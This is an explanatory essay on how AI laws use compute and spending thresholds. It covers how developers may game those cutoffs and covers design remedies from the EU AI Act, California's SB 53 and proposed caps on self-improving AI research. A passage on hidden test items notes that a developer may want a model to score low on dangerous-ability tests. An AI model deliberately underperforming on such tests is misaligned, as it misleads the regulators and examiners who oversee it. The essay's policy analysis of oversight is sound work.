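Developers also need to know before training whether a rule will apply to them. Schuett and colleagues point out that a law can't sensibly base pre-training duties on a model's abilities, because those abilities can appear unpredictably during training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives an early example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Small versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps partly reflect tests that give no credit for a near miss. Either way, a developer can estimate compute before training but can't be sure what the model will be able to do.

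The duties depend much more on details that vary between models. A biology model and a programming model trained with the same compute may need different safeguards, and the best safeguard for either may not have existed when the legislature voted. Schuett and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, therefore treat the threshold as a first filter and let a risk assessment determine any further requirements.

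This division of labour favours a fairly low number, because the assessment can release the developer of a harmless model from most further duties but never covers a dangerous model below the threshold. If the first duties were expensive, though, a low number would burden many harmless projects.

Numbers still suit some duties, including reporting deadlines and how often a company must test its models. Coverage can also depend partly on judgement, as it does when the European Commission designates a model below 10^25 operations. And a number can help a court apply a standard. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat training compute as evidence of whether a developer should have foreseen harm. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations would be outside California's frontier law, but a judge could still conclude that it should have known a model trained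 on that scale might be dangerous.

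## Rule designs that make a cutoff harder to game

If a law uses a numeric cutoff to decide which developers it covers, some will try to avoid being covered. Lawmakers can make this harder by adding a second test, or less rewarding by making less depend on any single cutoff. Most of the designs below already exist somewhere in AI law, but several make the law less predictable for small developers.

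### A power to reach below the line

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's test results, its autonomy, and how many people and businesses use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

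Because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, developers gain less from lawfully redesigning a model to stay under it. A developer that distils a large model into a student model at 9 × 10^24 operations avoids the presumption but could still end up with the same duties. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold only because its developer trains efficiently, even though that developer hasn't gamed the rule.

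The Commission has to know that a model deserves attention, and a developer below 10^25 does not have to notify it. The lower threshold at 10^23 helps somewhat, because most developers above it must keep technical documentation for the authorities. Regulators may also hesitate to act, as Britain's accounting review panel did. The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so it is too early to judge how seriously developers take the threat of designation.

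The flexibility creates a financial risk for small developers. If the heavier duties would cost a start-up $10 million and it sees a 5% chance of designation, it faces an expected cost of $500,000 before officials act. The law could reduce this worry by setting a floor, such as 10^24 operations, below which the Commission could not designate a model. The floor would be another bright line, but few developers could currently build a highly capable model below it.

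### Updating on a schedule

The California Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, and new ones every year after that. It must consider how early developers can tell whether the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the result. It must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards.

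An annual review mainly helps with a line that technical progress has left behind. It also makes it riskier to plan around a particular number, because the number may change before the next model is ready. But the department's criteria pull in different directions:

| Possible measure | Known before training? | Simple to determine? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly | Fairly, apart from disputed items such as synthetic data | Partly, from cloud companies' records |
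| Scores on tests of ability | No | Only if everyone uses the same test | Yes, with access to the model |
| Annual spending on AI research | Mostly | Fairly, apart from what counts as research | Partly, from audited accounts |

Test scores would track a model's ability most closely, but a developer can't know them in advance. The criteria therefore favour keeping compute as the measure or adding a financial one.

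An update can also move a cutoff in the wrong direction. Suppose a law sets its cutoff at a tenth of the largest training run, and the largest run grows fourfold in a year. The cutoff rises from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations. If better methods meanwhile cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds, a model that used to take 10^26 operations now takes 3.3 × 10^25, about a twelfth of the new cutoff. The higher cutoff is fine if the law is meant to cover whichever models are the most advanced, as California's definitions do. If the law is meant to cover models above a certain level of danger, the cutoff should have fallen.

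*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned in September 2024, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric itself as well as changing the number.

A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. That would have been faster than waiting for the legislature, but it would have given companies one official to lobby. Frequent changes also create uncertainty for a developer that plans its training a year ahead. Exempting training runs that have already begun would help, though it would also reward developers for starting early.

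### Joining measures with "or" or "and"

Lawmakers who distrust any single measure can combine several, and the word that joins them matters a great deal. Suppose a law has one line at 10^26 operations of training compute and another at $1 billion in annual spending on AI research:

| Company | Largest model | Research spending | Covered under "or"? | Covered under "and"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | $3 billion | Yes | Yes |
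| B | 9 × 10^25 | $3 billion | Yes | No |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | Yes | No |
| D | 3 × 10^24 | $20 million | No | No |

To escape under "or", company A has to get below both lines. Under "and", it can choose whichever is cheaper. If shrinking its training run would cost $40 million and getting its spending under the line would cost $500 million, the cost of escape is:

under "or": 40 + 500 = $540 million

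under "and": the smaller of 40 and 500 = $40 million

If compliance costs $60 million, company A complies under "or" and shrinks its model under "and". (The first figure is slightly too high, because a smaller training run also reduces spending.)

The 2022 chip export rule, for example, joined its two conditions with "and", so Nvidia had to lower only one specification to sell the A800. The 2023 rule joined its conditions with "or", and Nvidia had to cut far more from the H20 to comply.

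The drawback of "or" is that the rule covers more companies that pose little risk or can't easily afford to comply, such as company C. California avoids this by applying the heavier duties only to companies that meet both its compute and revenue tests.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI's August 2026 plan for a federal law, also joins two tests with "and". It covers a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. For now the spending test excludes almost nobody, because a run of that size costs around $100 million. If the price of computing halved, a developer could train one such model a year for $50 million and stay outside the law. The plan would have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, and the spending threshold would need the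 same review.

### Covering companies instead of models

Many ways of getting under a compute line involve changing how a developer builds one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating whole companies instead. Their sample wording applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect such a line to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

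Under this design, a company can't avoid the law by distilling a model, expanding a smaller one or relying on heavy inference. Nobody has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, either. A covered company could instead report regularly on any major abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found. The law could also address risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of a secret training method or the behaviour of hundreds of small models working together.

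Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered using dangerous abilities as the trigger, but they object that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Spending and revenue cutoffs can be gamed too. A company could divide its research among several subsidiaries, or record some of it as customer support. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law already has ways to deal with corporate splitting. American labour law can treat nominally separate companies as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls a group of companies. They also argue that attempts at evasion would be easy to notice because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. That is probably true of crude attempts, but noticing a scheme doesn't help if the law's definition permits it, as British law did in the 1980s when companies hid debts in joint ventures.

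A greater weakness is that a company might build a dangerous model for $200 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less compute, so such models may become a bigger problem than evasion.

This design benefits small developers. A start-up that spends $20 million a year knows that it is exempt without calculating its training compute. SB 53 is a hybrid, because a single model above 10^26 operations makes the whole company a frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such hybrids a sensible intermediate step.

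### Duties that rise in steps

A cutoff is most tempting to game when a company's whole burden depends on it, so lawmakers can spread the duties over several lines. Take the invented law that costs every developer above 10^26 operations $10 million, under which anyone planning a run of up to 1.2 × 10^26 would cut it back. Suppose lawmakers divide the same duties into four steps of $2.5 million, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 × 10^26. If shrinking a run is equally costly near each step, a developer will now cut back only if its plan is within 0.1 × 10^26 of the step below it:

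$250 million × 0.1² = $2.5 million

If developers' plans are spread evenly over this range, twice as many of them will trim their training runs, because there are four steps to stay under. Each will trim half as much on average, so the total reduction in compute is the same. The steps still help because a developer just below one of them avoids a quarter of the duties instead of all of them.

A law could increase some duties gradually with training compute, such as the required hours of outside auditing, so that no single operation makes much difference. Pakistan's switch from tax notches to kinks suggests that this would help. Other duties, such as reporting an incident, can't be scaled this way because a developer either does them or doesn't.

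The EU and California each have two steps already. More steps would give small developers more thresholds to track, but the lowest step could require only a one-page notice. The regulator would learn from these notices which companies were approaching the next threshold.

### Anti-avoidance clauses

AI rules already include narrow provisions against splitting one thing into several, such as SB 53's rule on affiliates' revenue and the November 2026 export rule on linked data centres.

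A general anti-avoidance clause, like those in tax law, could go further by letting the regulator treat a model as above a threshold if one of the main purposes of an arrangement was to keep it below.

Purpose alone is a poor test, as export chips show. Nvidia designed the RTX 6000D to fit the American limits, so a clause based only on purpose could forbid it, even though the redesign removed much of the performance the government wanted to limit. A workable clause would also have to depend on whether an arrangement leaves the risk largely unchanged. That is a difficult technical judgement, and lawmakers chose a numeric cutoff partly to avoid making it.

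The clause could also be harder on careless small companies than on careful large ones. A start-up that stopped training at 9.5 × 10^25 operations because it ran out of money might need records to prove that was the reason, while a large developer's lawyers would prepare a commercial justification for every run. Regulators could offer to rule on plans in advance, as tax authorities do for some transactions, but that would require expert staff and delay training.

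### Independent measurement and hidden test items

A better rule still fails if a company reports a false number or chooses which results to reveal. The independent laboratory that checks chips bound for China guards against both. New York City's hiring audits show that an independent audit is not enough if employers can withhold the results.

ARI's plan focuses on who chooses and pays the examiner. Government staff would conduct every examination at first. Accredited private organisations could join later, and in the final phase the developer and the government would each choose one examiner for each area of risk. If the two examiners' findings differed markedly, there would be a review. Developers would pay their fees through a fund run by the regulator, and no examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Passing would not give a developer legal immunity,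 so it would have less to gain from gaming the examination.

Finding enough examiners may be difficult. ARI acknowledges that no healthy market for them exists yet, and it proposes restricting moves between examiners and the companies they examine. Such moves are common in this small field. Some contributors to the November 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency services office.

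An examiner can also keep some test questions secret. If a model scores 95% on published questions and 70% on equally difficult unpublished ones, it has probably learned the published questions. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer may want a low score, and secrecy keeps it from training the model to fail particular questions. Secrecy is less effective if questions leak or if a developer can test many versions of a model on the same set, so examiners have to write new questions and limit attempts. Even a secret test can be a poor measure of the danger.

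Keeping the questions secret can be unfair to developers, because a company can't point out a fault in a question it has never seen. This matters if a few points decide its legal duties. An independent panel could review disputed questions without publishing them. The expense is also a heavier burden on small companies. A $2 million examination costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $2 billion and 10% for one that earns $20 million.

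### State standards and outside testing

The recommendations the Governor of California released on 18 November 2026 rely heavily on independent measurement. Outside testers would check every AI company against the state's baseline standards during training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for containing their models and shutting them down.

If the state set the standards, companies couldn't make their legal duties easier by promising less. A baseline that applied to every AI company would also remove the coverage cutoff that companies can now stay under. But a ten-person start-up can't do the same testing as OpenAI, so the state would probably have to vary the requirements by size or risk, which would create new cutoffs to game.

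California has begun to prepare for outside testing. The governor ordered agencies to speed up work on two recent laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The recommendations themselves need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on this after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

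Eight days before the governor's release, Ziosi and colleagues published their advice on putting SB 53 into practice. They favour "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. They explain that legislating too early may entrench ineffective policies and that waiting may leave the public exposed. They say the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

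The governor's recommendations and the Carnegie report agree that verification is needed and differ mainly on who should write the standards. The state could reasonably start with standards for testing and disclosure. If every developer had to use the same counting rules and report every test it ran, developers would find it harder to report results selectively, and the state would not yet have to decide which score counts as safe.

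### Caps on compute for self-improving AI

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Companies would publish monthly reports on their compute use, which independent evaluators would verify. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

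Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the office could impose the limits only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. A conditional limit gives companies a reason to make their progress look slower, whereas a permanent cap gives them a reason to report a share just below it.

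Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. If the final text ranks companies this way, they will have no fixed number to stay under, but a company in fifth or sixth place will not know whether the law covers it until it knows how fast its rivals are moving. Small developers would be largely unaffected.

A company can also lower its share by increasing the denominator. If it uses 30,000 of its 100,000 chips for self-improvement, its share is 30%. Buying another 50,000 chips to serve customers lowers the share to 20% without reducing the research. A company whose total compute quadruples in a year could do four times as much of this research at the same percentage. The quarterly reviews could correct for growth if the office looks at absolute amounts as well as shares.

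Classifying the work then becomes the new counting rule. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how it could work:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips and converts the different chips' hours into a common unit.
2. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
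4. An outside auditor checks them.

In one illustration, a company under no limits uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities. A company that has agreed to slow down uses 20% of its compute for this and 51% to serve customers.

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. The choice of definition can decide whether a company complies. Suppose AI agents working with little human direction use 10% of a company's compute, experiments that people direct use 20%, and safety tests that also produce useful training data use another 10%:

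| What the rule counts | Share of compute | Under a 20% cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Research that AI systems do largely by themselves | 10% | Yes |
| All work whose main purpose is to improve capabilities | 30% | No |
| All work that improves capabilities at all | 40% | No |

The narrowest rule would tempt companies to put people nominally in charge of automated research. The broadest rule would leave less room for relabelling but would discourage safety research that happens to make models more capable. To check whether human direction is real, ARI proposes examining whether people can intervene before a system's work feeds into further research, and whether they have enough time and information to assess that work. Companies would report the results to the federal government every quarter, along with the share of compute used for autonomous research, but the plan sets no cap.

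Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misclassify work or do it elsewhere. They estimate that additional safeguards could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, so regulators would have to set the cap below the level they wanted.

They also suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that a company has classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in that category were misclassified, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the offending projects:

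1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would fall to about 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the problem from the company's own description. The cost of independent evaluation under Becker's bill is undecided, and logging and reviewing every job could be expensive even for a large company.

Some lawmakers want to ban this research temporarily. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a separate package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that U.S. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill that would ban it until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. Under a ban, regulators would not have to calculate a share, but they would still have to define self-improvement. The definition would matter more than under a cap, because a company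 could not do even a small amount of the prohibited research.
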